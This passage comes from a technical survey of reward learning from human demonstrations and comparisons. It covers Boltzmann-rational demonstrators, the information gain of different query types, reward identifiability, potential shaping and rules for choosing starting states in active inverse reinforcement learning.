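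In practice, β may well differ between demonstrations and comparisons. Suppose she steers the robot with an awkward controller, so that her demonstrations have β = 1, but judges finished routes with β = 3. A comparison then gives 0.91 bits and a demonstration 0.68. If the two values of β are swapped, a demonstration gives 1.25 bits and a comparison 0.63. A learner that wrongly assumes she demonstrates carefully will therefore misinterpret her answers and also ask for a demonstration when a comparison would be more informative.

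### What to ask after the first demonstration

The value of a request also depends on the information the learner already has. Suppose β is 1 and the person has given one demonstration. The learner can then request another demonstration or ask her to compare two routes.

| She first walked | Gain from a second demonstration (bits) | Gain from the best comparison (bits) | Routes compared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
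| A | 0.24 | 0.27 | A and C |
| B or D | 0.38 | 0.39 | A and D |
| C | 0.29 | 0.47 | A and D |

The comparison is now better in every case, though only slightly after A or B. The gap is largest after C, when the learner is fairly sure that w is either 1.5 or 4. Comparing A with D separates those values well, because she prefers A by 3 points if w is 1.5 and D by 2 points if w is 4. She would hardly ever walk D, and at w = 4 she would hardly ever walk A, so demonstrations almost never reveal how she ranks the two. A comparison can reveal this because it can include routes she would hardly ever walk.

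Jeon and colleagues looked for this pattern in an experiment with eight grid worlds of 25 by 25 coloured cells. The reward was a weighted sum of the red, green and blue in each cell. The learner could ask questions in four worlds, each with ten start and goal pairs, and was tested in the other four. One version of the learner could ask only for demonstrations, another only for comparisons, and a third for whichever looked better at each step. Each version asked ten questions, and the results are averages over 50 true rewards.

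The simulated person never made a mistake, so every answer ruled out some candidate rewards outright. The first demonstrations ruled out a great many, but further ones soon added little. Comparisons ruled out candidates more slowly but eventually eliminated more. The learner that could use both ended with fewer candidates than the one using only demonstrations. It also had lower regret, which is the reward lost by acting on the learned reward instead of the true one. It reached this result in fewer questions than the learner using only comparisons.

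Error-free answers favour demonstrations, as the bottom row of the β table shows. The selection rule also favoured them. It scored a demonstration by the average number of candidates it would leave, but a comparison by the number left after the less helpful of its two answers, which can't be smaller than the average. The switch to comparisons happened despite both advantages, so that half of the result is more convincing.

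Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, explain why further demonstrations eventually add little information. They assume a person who makes no errors, and measure the volume of the set of rewards consistent with her answers. In a small grid world with two features, five demonstrations left a smaller set than five answers of any other kind, and a single demonstration produced most of the reduction. Comparisons narrowed the set steadily and roughly matched demonstrations after 15 to 20 answers.

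With unlimited answers, however, comparisons reveal more than demonstrations. Larian and colleagues prove that the complete set of comparisons leaves a smaller set of possible rewards than the complete set of demonstrations, provided that at least one ranking doesn't already follow from the demonstrations. A demonstration shows that the best trajectory beats the others from the same start. Comparisons can establish this too, and they can also rank two inferior trajectories or two that start in different places.

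Suppose that in the courtyard example w could be any number, its true value is 1.5, and she never errs. The learner can infer only that w is between 1 and 2, however often she walks B. If she also says that she prefers C to A, the learner can raise the lower limit to 4/3. This doesn't change which route the learner should take unless builders fence off B, in which case the learner knows that C is the better detour. Adding comparisons to a full set of demonstrations helps mainly when the learner has to act somewhere new.

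### A learner that weighs cost against information

Fitzgerald and colleagues built a learner, INQUIRE, that calculates before each question how much information it would gain from a demonstration, a comparison, a correction or a yes-or-no rating, then asks for the most informative one. They tested it on three simulated tasks in which it could request demonstrations: controlling a linear system, landing a spacecraft and arranging toppings on a pizza. In all three it asked for one demonstration and then switched to comparisons, though in the landing task it occasionally asked for another demonstration. In a fourth task, estimating eight numbers directly, it could not request demonstrations. It asked for corrections in the first 14 to 18 questions and comparisons after that.

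When the robot had to ask all 20 questions from the same starting state, a learner restricted to demonstrations did badly, because the simulated teacher always gave the best trajectory it could find and so had little new to show. INQUIRE did better than every learner restricted to one kind of question. When the starting state changed between questions, demonstrations stayed useful for longer. INQUIRE can't choose its starting state, and Fitzgerald and colleagues expect it would do better if it could.

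A real person makes mistakes, so a second demonstration from the same state can still help to average them out. In the courtyard at β = 1, the second demonstration provides 0.29 bits of information on average, compared with 0.68 for the first. Even this smaller gain assumes that the person chooses afresh each time instead of repeating the first demonstration.

INQUIRE used a wider range of query types once each type carried a penalty. Fitzgerald and colleagues set the penalties at 20 for a demonstration, 15 for a correction, 10 for a comparison and 5 for a rating. INQUIRE then shifted towards ratings, which had the lowest penalty, at the start in the linear system and throughout the landing task. It may have favoured ratings partly because it interprets them generously, counting an approved trajectory as better than all the others.

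INQUIRE's use of costs is also questionable, because it divides the information gain by the logarithm of the cost, not by the cost itself. A demonstration with a cost of 20 then needs only 1.3 times the information of a comparison with a cost of 10 to be chosen, not twice as much. At β = 3 in the courtyard, the demonstration gives 1.4 times as much, so INQUIRE's rule would choose it even though the comparison gives more bits per unit of cost. The logarithm also makes the choice depend on the unit in which costs are measured. Multiplying every cost by ten would lower the required ratio from 1.3 to 1.15.

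Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty for the person's time from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when the penalty outweighs the gain for every question. This avoids the logarithm, but someone has to decide how many bits a minute of a person's time is worth.

A demonstration may also teach the robot how to do something, a benefit that none of these calculations include. *Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (2025) tests its own method against a robot that can ask about a preference or request a demonstration of a skill. That robot scores a preference question by its information gain and a demonstration by how much it would raise the chance of carrying out the remaining tasks safely. If a robot can't yet pick up a cup, raising that chance may matter far more than gaining information about preferences.

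### One demonstration, then comparisons

DemPref is the best-known method that combines demonstrations and comparisons. It forms a starting belief about the reward function from demonstrations, then uses comparisons to refine it. Palan and colleagues introduced the method in 2019, and Bıyık and colleagues extended it.

The first experiment used three simulated tasks: driving on a motorway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a Fetch robot arm. A planner given the true reward produced the demonstrations, and a simulated person with Boltzmann errors answered the comparisons. The experiment measured success by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones.

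| Task | Comparisons needed after one demonstration | Comparisons needed without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 10 | 30 |
| Landing | 10 | 35 |
| Robot arm | 10 | 20 |

One demonstration thus replaced between 10 and 25 comparisons, which saves time even if a demonstration takes several times as long to give as a comparison. These figures probably overstate its value, though, because the learner chose its comparisons by volume removal. Bıyık and colleagues found in later simulations that learning is considerably faster when comparisons are chosen by information gain, so a learner that chose them that way would have needed the demonstration less. A demonstration still helped in those simulations, most clearly when the learner had asked only a few questions.

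Three demonstrations were better than one for landing, and for driving during the first ten comparisons. On the robot arm, three were worse than one, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to good demonstrations being harder to produce on the arm, and to several poor ones leading the learner to assign high probability to the wrong reward function. Their update may also have contributed, because it leaves out the normaliser and each further demonstration gives that error more weight.

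Palan and colleagues also found a way to learn more from a poor demonstration. After using it to set the initial belief, the robot shows it again as a third option beside two new trajectories. The person ranks all three, and her favourite replaces the demonstration in the next question. For driving, ten of these questions did as well as about 20 ordinary ones after a good demonstration, and as well as far more than 25 after a poor one. Including the old trajectory ensures that each question has at least one sensible option, which helps most when the robot's own proposals are bad.

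In the user study, 15 people used a keyboard to steer a real Fetch arm and trained it to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person used two systems, one that learned from five demonstrations and one that learned from a single demonstration and 15 comparisons. The robot then performed the task in a new arrangement, and the participants judged the results.

Participants significantly preferred the robot trained with comparisons, both for how well it did the task and as a system to use again (p = 0.02 for each). They did not find it significantly easier to train, perhaps because it took about 45 seconds to produce each question. The robot trained on demonstrations alone often didn't reach for the goal because it had learned to put too much weight on avoiding the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test arrangements.

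This is good evidence that a few comparisons can make up for bad demonstrations, but it doesn't show that comparisons are better in general. Palan and colleagues gave one system five demonstrations and the other one demonstration plus 15 comparisons, numbers they chose so that both would learn equally well from a simulated person. The real participants had trouble with the keyboard, as several of them said, and this hurt the system with five demonstrations more. Palan and colleagues also present the update without the normaliser as their Bayesian IRL step. If the system they compared against used this update too, the study tested demonstrations with a flawed method of learning from them.

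### Whether demonstrations should come first

Bıyık and colleagues present a theorem that collecting demonstrations first and then choosing comparisons gives at least as much information as doing so in the reverse order.

A set of demonstrations and comparisons gives the same total information whatever order the answers arrive in. That total is the information in the demonstrations plus whatever the comparisons add. The order matters only when the learner is choosing what to ask, because a learner that has already seen the demonstrations can look for the comparison that adds most to them.

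This argument is correct for a single comparison. In the courtyard at β = 1, a learner that first asks for a comparison of A and C and then sees a demonstration gains 0.95 bits in total. A learner that sees the demonstration first can choose its comparison based on the route she walks. If it asks about A and C when she walks A, and about A and D otherwise, it gains 1.06 bits in total.

The argument does not hold for several comparisons. DemPref chooses questions greedily, picking each for its immediate gain without planning later ones. The proof assumes that the greedy series chosen after the demonstration adds at least as much as the series chosen without it. This assumption can fail because the question that is best on its own can be a poor choice as the first of two.

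The theorem fails in a small example. Suppose her penalty for crossing a cell of grass is equivalent to either 0 or 2 extra steps, her penalty for a cell in full sun is also either 0 or 2, and the four combinations are equally likely. The learner needs 2 bits to identify both penalties, and she answers comparisons without error. A learner that starts with comparisons asks whether she would take one extra step to avoid a cell of grass, then asks the same about sun. Each answer gives a full bit, the most that any comparison can, so after two answers the learner knows both penalties.

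Now suppose she first gives a demonstration in which she faces the same two choices and makes each correctly only 65% of the time. She avoids both the grass and the sun, so the learner gives a probability of 0.42 to her minding both, 0.23 to her minding only the grass, 0.23 to her minding only the sun, and 0.12 to her minding neither. Asking about grass alone is now worth 0.93 bits. Asking whether she would take three extra steps to avoid a cell of grass and a cell of sun together is worth 0.98 bits, because only someone who minds both would say yes.

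The greedy learner therefore asks the second question. If she says no, three combinations remain, and one more comparison isn't enough to distinguish them all. By symmetry, the same happens whatever she demonstrates. Asking for the demonstration first therefore reduces the information the learner ends up with from 2 bits to 1.67 on average.

The example proves that the theorem doesn't hold for a greedy series of questions, but not that starting with a demonstration is usually bad. Bıyık and colleagues tested this order in four simulated tasks, with one demonstration and up to 15 comparisons. Putting the demonstration first was consistently but only slightly better. They gave the learner the best available trajectory as its demonstration, so the test provides little evidence about poor demonstrations.

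The theorem also assumes that the robot collects demonstrations passively, without choosing what they are about. If the learner can choose the situation, it can aim a later demonstration at whatever is still uncertain, just as it can with a comparison. Waiting is then useful for both kinds of request, so the argument no longer supports either order. Bıyık and colleagues accept that when the learner controls several sources, the best order may depend on how informative and how demanding each one is. The theorem takes the demonstrations as given, so it does not help to decide whether one is worth requesting at all.

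### With thousands of answers

Demonstrations also commonly come first where data are plentiful. Jeon and colleagues note that Borja Ibarz and co-authors, who trained agents to play Atari games in 2018, set this order by hand, so that the reward model learned first from human demonstrations and then from comparisons. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a language model from 2022, also began with demonstrations. People wrote answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune the language model, and then ranked answers that the model had produced, which OpenAI used to train the reward model. Here the demonstrations came first for a different reason, which is that people can only usefully rank a model's answers once some of them are worth reading.

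*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* is the broadest recent test of feedback types at this scale. It simulated six kinds: ratings, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for groups of similar states and actions, and comparisons between such groups. The ten environments included simulated walking robots, a robot arm and motorway driving. For each kind of feedback, a neural network learned a reward from 10,000 examples, most of them trajectory segments of up to 50 steps. An agent then trained on that reward.

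Scores and comparisons for groups of states generally gave the best agents, but demonstrations gave the best one in a swimming task. Other kinds of feedback generally matched or beat ordinary comparisons, which casts doubt on using ordinary comparisons as the default.

The rewards learned from demonstrations agreed less closely with the true reward than most of the other rewards. Yet in the humanoid robot task, an agent trained on such a reward performed almost as well as the expert. A reward can lead to good behaviour even if it scores mediocre behaviour wrongly, and we would expect such errors when the data show only the best behaviour.

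The low agreement may also come from training the network to treat each demonstration as the winner of a comparison with random behaviour. This avoids computing a normaliser, but almost any sensible reward ranks an expert above random behaviour, so each comparison carries little information. In the courtyard, it would be like learning from her choice of B only that B is better than D, which is true for every w and so gives no information about w. The study found that comparing against random behaviour worked better than comparing against other inferior trajectories, so the remedy isn't as simple as choosing harder comparisons.

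Giving every kind of feedback the same 10,000 examples also leaves out how much effort each example takes. The demonstrations came from agents already trained on the true reward, which could produce as many as the experiment needed. A person who can compare two clips in a few seconds might need many times as long to demonstrate the same behaviour, if she can do it at all. When the simulated feedback contained errors, the rewards learned from ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those learned from demonstrations, though the rewards learned from demonstrations agreed with it less to begin with.

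Averaging the rewards learned from all six kinds matched the best single kind in one running task, but in a walking task it did no better than the six did on average when used separately. Preliminary tests suggested that combining a selected few works better than combining all six.

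## What demonstrations leave undetermined

If w is 1.5 and she never errs, she always takes B, and even unlimited demonstrations show only that w is between 1 and 2. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of a given kind would determine its value, so w is not identifiable from perfect demonstrations in this courtyard.

The feasible set is the set of all rewards that make the demonstrated behaviour optimal. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), Ng and Russell introduced the idea implicitly in 2000. Here the feasible set is only the interval from 1 to 2, because the learner has assumed that only length and grass matter and that each step has a penalty of exactly 1. If each step instead has a penalty of c, and each cell of grass adds a further penalty of g, then B is at least as good as A when g is at least c, and at least as good as C when g is at most 2c. Every pair with c ≤ g ≤ 2c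 is therefore feasible. The set is far larger if the reward can be a separate number for every state and action.

### Indifference, units and constants

The pair c = g = 0 is also feasible, since every route is then equally good. Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no number of further demonstrations, in any number of environments, can rule this reward out. A learner has to exclude it by assumption, for example by assuming that the demonstrator takes every optimal action at least some of the time. An indifferent person would then sometimes take each of the four routes.

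Demonstrations also cannot determine the scale of the reward. The pairs (1, 1.5), (2, 3) and (10, 15) all produce the same ranking of routes. The scale matters only if the learner has to weigh her reward against something outside it, such as another person's reward.

In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward changes nothing either. In the courtyard it can matter, because the routes vary in length. Adding 1 to the reward of each step would remove the penalty for walking, and at w = 1.5 the best route would change from B to C. For endless tasks with rewards attached to states, Amin and Singh prove that positive rescaling and a constant shift are the only changes that preserve the best behaviour in every environment, so behaviour in a different environment could reveal any other change.

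### Potential shaping

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a less obvious ambiguity in 1999. Pick any number Φ(s), called a potential, for each state, with Φ = 0 where the task ends. Then add to the reward of every step from s to s′ the amount

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, the discounted additions come to

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between s₀ and sₙ is added when she arrives and subtracted when she leaves, so it cancels. Φ(sₙ) is zero at the end of the task, so the return of every trajectory from s₀ changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀). The ranking of the trajectories and the gaps between their returns stay the same.

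For example, at w = 1.5 the six steps of route B might have rewards of −1, −1, −2.5, −1, −1 and −1, where the third step goes onto the grass. If the second step leads to a cell with a bench, and that cell has a potential of 5 while every other cell has 0, the rewards without discounting become −1, 4, −7.5, −1, −1 and −1. Both lists add up to −7.5 and predict the same walks, although anyone who inspected the second would think that she loves the bench and strongly dislikes the grass.

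Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole feasible set of a perfect demonstrator in a task of fixed length. Leaving out the dependence on time, it consists of the rewards of the form

r(s, a) = V(s) − Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − A(s, a)

V can be any function of the state, and the two terms containing it are potential shaping. A is zero for the actions a perfect demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Her demonstrations therefore don't determine the shaping or how much worse the rejected actions are.

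### Places she never goes and things she can't affect

If she always walks B, the learner gets no demonstrations through the cells along C. Suppose a flower bed there is worth x to her. At w = 1.5, C without the flowers is half a step worse than B, so x can be at most 0.5, or she would have taken C, but it has no lower limit. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, prove that, in general, rewards in states a perfect demonstrator could reach but doesn't visit can take almost any value, as long as they aren't high enough to make her go there.

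Imperfect demonstrators eventually visit every state they can reach, so this ambiguity remains only for states that nobody can reach, such as a garden behind a locked door.

Demonstrations can also reveal nothing about a feature's weight even when every state is reachable. She may dislike noise near a study window, but no courtyard route passes the window. The noise feature is then zero on all four routes, so its weight doesn't affect the reward of any route. The posterior for that weight stays equal to the prior, however many demonstrations she gives and whatever errors she makes. The same is true if all four routes pass the window equally often.

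The weather is a harder case, because it varies but she can't influence it. Even if she loves sunshine, her choice of route can't show it. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) prove in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, the reward can't be identified from any number of demonstrators, even if that part behaves differently in each one's environment.

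Restricting the reward to a few known features can remove much of this ambiguity. Rolland and colleagues studied a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates at random. When they allowed a separate reward for each of 400 states and 20 actions, demonstrations in two environments did not identify the reward. When they assumed that it was a weighted sum of sales, existing capital and new investment, they recovered it exactly. In the courtyard, a reward made only of length and grass can't express a fondness for the bench, so restricting the reward to those features removes the shaping problem. But if she really is fond of the bench, that restriction is a false assumption, and the learner's certainty depends on it.

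### Why some randomness helps

Now suppose she errs, with β = 1. For any two routes, the Boltzmann formula gives

log [P(B) / P(C)] = β [R(B) − R(C)] = β (2 − w)

At w = 1.5 she takes B on 50.2% of days and C on 30.4%. The logarithm of their ratio is 0.5, so w must be 1.5. Even an unlimited number of perfect walks would only narrow w to between 1 and 2. Her mistakes make it possible to determine the exact value because she makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

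The table compares two values of w that both make B the best route.

| Walks out of 100 | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| w = 1.2, no errors | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 1.8, no errors | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| w = 1.2, β = 1 | 31 | 47 | 21 | 1 |
| w = 1.8, β = 1 | 10 | 49 | 40 | 1 |

Errors help only when the candidates agree on what is best. The earlier candidates 0, 1.5 and 4 disagreed, and a demonstration gave more bits about them as β rose. Even when the candidates agree, learning from errors is slow, and a learner that starts out undecided between 1.2 and 1.8 typically needs 15 to 20 independent walks to become 95% sure.

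Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found the same effect with other kinds of error. They simulated people with eight different departures from rationality, such as optimism and short-sightedness, and gave the learner an exact model of each. For seven of the eight, some strength of the bias let the learner infer the reward better than it could from a perfectly rational person. In one of their examples, a driver who plans ahead merges in the same way whether or not she likes speed, but a short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if she likes it. The comparison used the most informative strength of each bias, and many other strengths made inference worse, so the result is no reason to prefer biased demonstrators in general.

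A learner can benefit from demonstrators' errors without a full model of them. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume only an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. Suppose two people share her taste. One walks C and is known to be at most 0.6 short of the best route, which requires w to be at least 1.4. The other walks A and is at most 1.2 short, which requires w to be at most 1.6. If these limits are trustworthy, the two flawed walks together place w between 1.4 and 1.6, a narrower range than any number of perfect walks could give. Such limits are hard to find, because measuring how far someone falls short would normally require knowing the reward.

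### What the learner must know about β

The frequencies determine only β multiplied by the difference in reward, so a careful person with mild preferences can behave identically to a careless person with strong ones. Without a value for β, the learner can't determine the scale of the reward.

The learner can still determine the ratio w, as long as β is the same for every choice. Suppose β is really 2 but the learner assumes 1. It infers that w is 1 from how often she takes B rather than C, and that w is 2 from how often she takes B rather than A. These estimates contradict each other, which shows that the assumed β is wrong. Only β = 2 with w = 1.5 fits all the frequencies. This works because the penalty is fixed at 1 per step, which sets the scale of the reward. If c and g were both free, the learner would find the correct ratio of g to c but not the size of either.

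If β changes from one choice to another, even the ratio can be wrong. The demonstrator might pay close attention at the edge of the grass and little elsewhere, and the learner would attribute the difference in care to a difference in reward.

The errors must also follow the Boltzmann formula, or some other known rule that ties how often they happen to how much reward they lose. A person who takes her second choice on one day in ten, however bad it is, reveals only the order of her preferences. Skalse and colleagues stress that, unlike Boltzmann noise, many kinds of noise don't reveal the size of reward differences. Most of the theory assumes that β is known, including the work of Villin and colleagues, who show that a wrong value adds an error to their guarantees.

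### Demonstrations and comparisons with unlimited data

Skalse and colleagues worked out which changes to the reward would be undetectable from each kind of data, even with an unlimited amount of it. The table gives their results for rewards that depend on the state and action. "Noisy" means Boltzmann errors with a known β.

| Kind of answer | What remains undetermined |
| --- | --- |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Nothing |
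| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Shaping with equal potential at every starting state; rewards in unreachable states |
| Noisy demonstrations | All shaping; rewards in unreachable states |
| Perfect comparisons of whole trajectories | At least as much as with noisy ones, plus the scale |
| Perfect demonstrations | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal in the states she visits |

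The result for noisy demonstrations holds both for Ramachandran and Amir's action-level model and for the causal maximum-entropy model.

If every trajectory starts in the same place, noisy demonstrations and noisy comparisons of whole trajectories leave exactly the same things undetermined. If the courtyard has two entrances, comparisons can reveal more. The demonstrator can say that she prefers one walk from the north gate to another from the south gate, whereas her demonstrations only show how she crosses from the gate where the learner put her. The extra information doesn't help a robot that can't choose its gate.

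Demonstrations and comparisons are equally informative with unlimited data, but they may differ with only ten or twenty answers. At w = 1.5 and β = 1, she walks D only about once in 110 crossings, whereas the first comparison can include D.

Comparisons of short stretches of behaviour reveal more because they can isolate a single step. If the reward of a step is r, she prefers taking it to doing nothing with probability e^(βr) / (1 + e^(βr)), and the learner can solve this for r. With β = 1, she would choose a step with reward −2.5 over doing nothing 7.6% of the time. Such questions would immediately show that the learner is wrong to infer that she likes the bench. But it is hard to see how a person would answer them, since she probably has no opinion about a single step apart from where it leads.

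Perfect comparisons can be less useful than perfect demonstrations when outcomes involve chance. In the earlier example, she chooses between a sure route of 6 steps and a gate that is open half the time, which makes the trip 4 steps or 10. Comparisons show that she prefers 4 steps to 6 and 6 to 10. Rewards of −4, −6 and −10 fit that order, and so do −4, −9 and −10. The sure route has the higher expected reward under the first set, but the gate does under the second. A single perfect demonstration rules out the second set, because she takes the sure route.

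### When the ambiguity matters

Ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the demonstrations leads to the same behaviour in the situation where the robot will act. If the robot will only cross this courtyard, it doesn't matter whether w is 1.2 or 1.8. Skalse and colleagues find that, in a fixed environment, most kinds of data are enough to determine an optimal policy, with perfect comparisons as the main exception. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* notes that many methods ignore ambiguity for this reason, and that the problem appeared when researchers moved learned rewards to new environments.

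The bench example shows what can go wrong. Each courtyard route has the same return under the original reward as under the shaped one, so neither noisy demonstrations nor comparisons of whole routes can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose a new yard is identical except that the step that led to the bench now leads onto a winding paved path, with nine more steps to the far side. Both rewards subtract 1 for each of those nine steps.

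| Route in the new yard | Original reward | Shaped reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| C | **−8** | −8 |
| D | −11.5 | −11.5 |
| Winding path, 11 steps | −11 | **−6** |

The robot with the shaped reward gets 5 for a step towards a bench that it never reaches, so it never loses the 5. It takes the winding path, and its regret is 3.

This happens because the learner attached the bonus to the action. If it had attached the bonus to arriving at the bench, the robot would not have collected it in the new yard. But letting rewards depend on where a step leads creates another problem when outcomes are random. Suppose trying the gate is worth −4 if it is open and −10 if it is shut, with equal chances. Swapping the two numbers leaves the average at −7, so her behaviour would be the same. If the gate in a new yard is open nine times in ten, the average is −4.6 with the original numbers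 and −9.4 with the swapped ones, and only the original numbers make the gate better than the sure route. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the dynamics have changed, any average value can be given to the action by some reward that fits the old data.

Amin and Singh measured the error in learned rewards using simulated mazes of 100 cells, where one cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. Even for the best reward they could learn from behaviour in a single maze, the largest error in any cell averaged more than 5.

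### Demonstrations under two sets of dynamics

A demonstration in the yard that exposes the robot's mistake would have prevented it. If she takes C there, the potential of the bench can be at most 3, because otherwise the winding path would have been better. If she errs at a known rate, how often she takes the winding path determines the potential exactly.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, turned this idea into a theorem. They assume the causal maximum-entropy model with known β and an endless task, and suppose that the learner knows her whole policy π. They first show that the rewards consistent with one environment are exactly

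r(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where v can be any function of the state. On a grid of 100 cells with four moves, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The probabilities in each cell add up to 1, so her policy supplies only 300 independent facts, and the 100 values of v remain free.

If she follows the same reward in a second environment, the formula must hold there too, with a new policy, new dynamics and a second unknown function. Setting the two expressions for r equal gives 400 equations in 200 unknowns. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then identifiable up to an added constant if the two environments are "value-distinguishing", meaning that any shaping other than a constant can be detected in at least one of them.

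Two different discount rates can do the same job, because shaping cancels only at the rate it was built for. If the bench's potential of 5 cancels at a discount of γ, a person with a discount of γ̃ who reaches the bench on step t + 1 is left with 5γ̃ᵗ(γ − γ̃), which would attract her to the bench or repel her. But nobody can set a person's patience, so the learner would need two people who want the same things and differ in patience by a known amount. Different dynamics are more practical because the yard can be set up differently.

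Rolland and colleagues replaced the value-distinguishing condition with an equivalent one that is easy to check. It requires a matrix built from the two sets of dynamics and discount rates to have rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The check doesn't use any data on behaviour, so a learner that knows the dynamics can do it before asking anyone for a demonstration. On a grid of 100 cells, changing the chance of a random slip from 20% to 40% was enough to meet the condition.

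They also show that a learner can act well in a third environment without identifying the reward. Every reward still consistent with the earlier demonstrations gives optimal behaviour there if and only if demonstrations in that environment would not narrow the set of rewards further. In a grid with random wind that the demonstrators couldn't influence, no number of demonstrators could identify the reward. But after four had acted under different wind patterns, a fifth added no further information, and the learned reward gave the right policy under a new pattern.

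All these results assume that the learner knows the policies exactly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the rank condition guarantees little with a finite number of demonstrations. In their example, a person prefers one of two states. Her actions have no effect on which state she reaches in the first environment and a very slight effect in the second. The rank condition holds however slight that effect is. Yet a reward that favours the wrong state, the opposite of hers, explains her behaviour almost perfectly in both environments, because her actions make so little difference in either. In a third environment, where actions have a large effect, a robot with the reversed reward does very badly.

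Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore replace the yes-or-no condition with a measure of how much the two sets of dynamics differ, based on the angles between the shaping terms that each leaves hidden. When the angles are smaller, the learned reward must fit the demonstrations more accurately before it is safe to use elsewhere, and the learner needs more demonstrations.

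## Choosing the situation in which to ask

A demonstration in a well-chosen second yard can reveal something about the reward that no number of demonstrations in the first yard would, so the learner needs a way to choose the yard. It can often choose the state she starts from, the task or the dynamics, though not what she does once she starts. Researchers call this active inverse reinforcement learning. Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano introduced it in 2009, and most later work has focused on choosing the starting state.

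### Rules for choosing the starting state

Suppose a neighbouring yard has three gates, and the learner can ask her to start from any of them. The learner again assigns probability one third to each of w = 0, 1.5 and 4, and she is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

- From the north gate, two routes have the same length, but one crosses a cell of grass.
- From the south gate, the short way crosses two cells of grass, and the paved way takes six more steps.
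- From the east gate, four paved routes have the same length.

The south gate is the useful one because the best route from there depends on w. Someone with w = 0 or 1.5 should take the short route, and someone with w = 4 should take the paved one. From the north gate, the paved route is at least as good for any w, and from the east gate, w makes no difference. The table shows the gates' scores under three published rules, with information gain in the last column. Entropies are in bits, and bold marks the highest-scoring gate.

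| Gate | Uncertainty about her action probabilities | Risk of the current policy | Entropy of her action | Information gain about w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North | **1.58** | 0 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| South | 0.92 | **2** | 0.89 | **0.62** |
| East | 0 | 0 | **2.00** | 0 |

Lopes and his co-authors ask for a demonstration in the state where the learner is least sure how likely she is to take each action. The learner computes her action probabilities under every candidate reward, sorts them into bins, and computes the entropy of the distribution over bins. From the north gate she takes the paved route with probability 0.50, 0.82 or 0.98, depending on w. With ten bins, each value falls into a different bin, which gives an entropy of 1.58 bits. From the south gate she takes the short way with probability 0.998, 0.953 or 0.119, and the first two share a bin, so the entropy is lower. The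 learner therefore asks at the north gate, even though the paved route is a best route there under every candidate w and a demonstration would only show how firmly she prefers it.

Bajgar and colleagues make this objection in their 2025 paper on PAC apprenticeship learning, using their own two-state example. The example is less convincing than the objection itself, because it treats 0.9997 and 0.999994 as different probabilities. With the ten bins they use for this rule in their experiments, both values would fall in the same bin, and the rule would pick the right state.

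Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with the policy the robot would run if it stopped asking now. They sample candidate rewards from the posterior and compute the policy's regret from each starting state under each candidate. A state's score is a high percentile of those regrets, typically the 95th. The robot asks for a demonstration from the state with the highest score and stops asking once that score falls below a chosen safety threshold. The 2009 rule has no comparable test for when to stop.

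In the yard, a robot that plans with the mean w of 1.83 takes the short way from the south gate. If w is really 4, which has a probability of one third, it loses 2. The 95th percentile of the loss is therefore 2, and the rule selects the south gate. In simulated grids of 64 cells with 48 random features, Brown and colleagues' rule reduced regret faster than the 2009 rule or random choice.

This rule can go wrong when it asks for a single action, because the regret from a starting state includes mistakes the robot would make later. Bajgar and colleagues give an example in which the robot makes one choice at a gate and another at a junction. At the gate, one turning is worth 2 and the other −2, and both lead to the junction, where one turning is worth 10 and the other −10. The robot knows these values but not which turning has which. The risk is highest at the gate, since a robot starting there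 may make both mistakes, so the rule asks about the gate. With a discount of 0.9 and equal chances of starting in either place, the robot's average regret is 10.5. Asking about the gate lowers it only to 9.5, while asking about the junction lowers it to 1. A whole demonstration from the gate would avoid the problem, because it would also show which turning to take at the junction.

Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park published the first rule for whole trajectories in 2023. For each starting state, the learner predicts the trajectories the demonstrator might take, measures how unpredictable her action is at every step, and adds up these entropies. Her action may be hard to predict because the learner's estimate of her reward function is uncertain or because she has several equally good options, and the rule does not distinguish between the two. The east gate, with four equally good routes,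 scores 2 bits, the maximum for four options, and would still score 2 bits after a thousand demonstrations.

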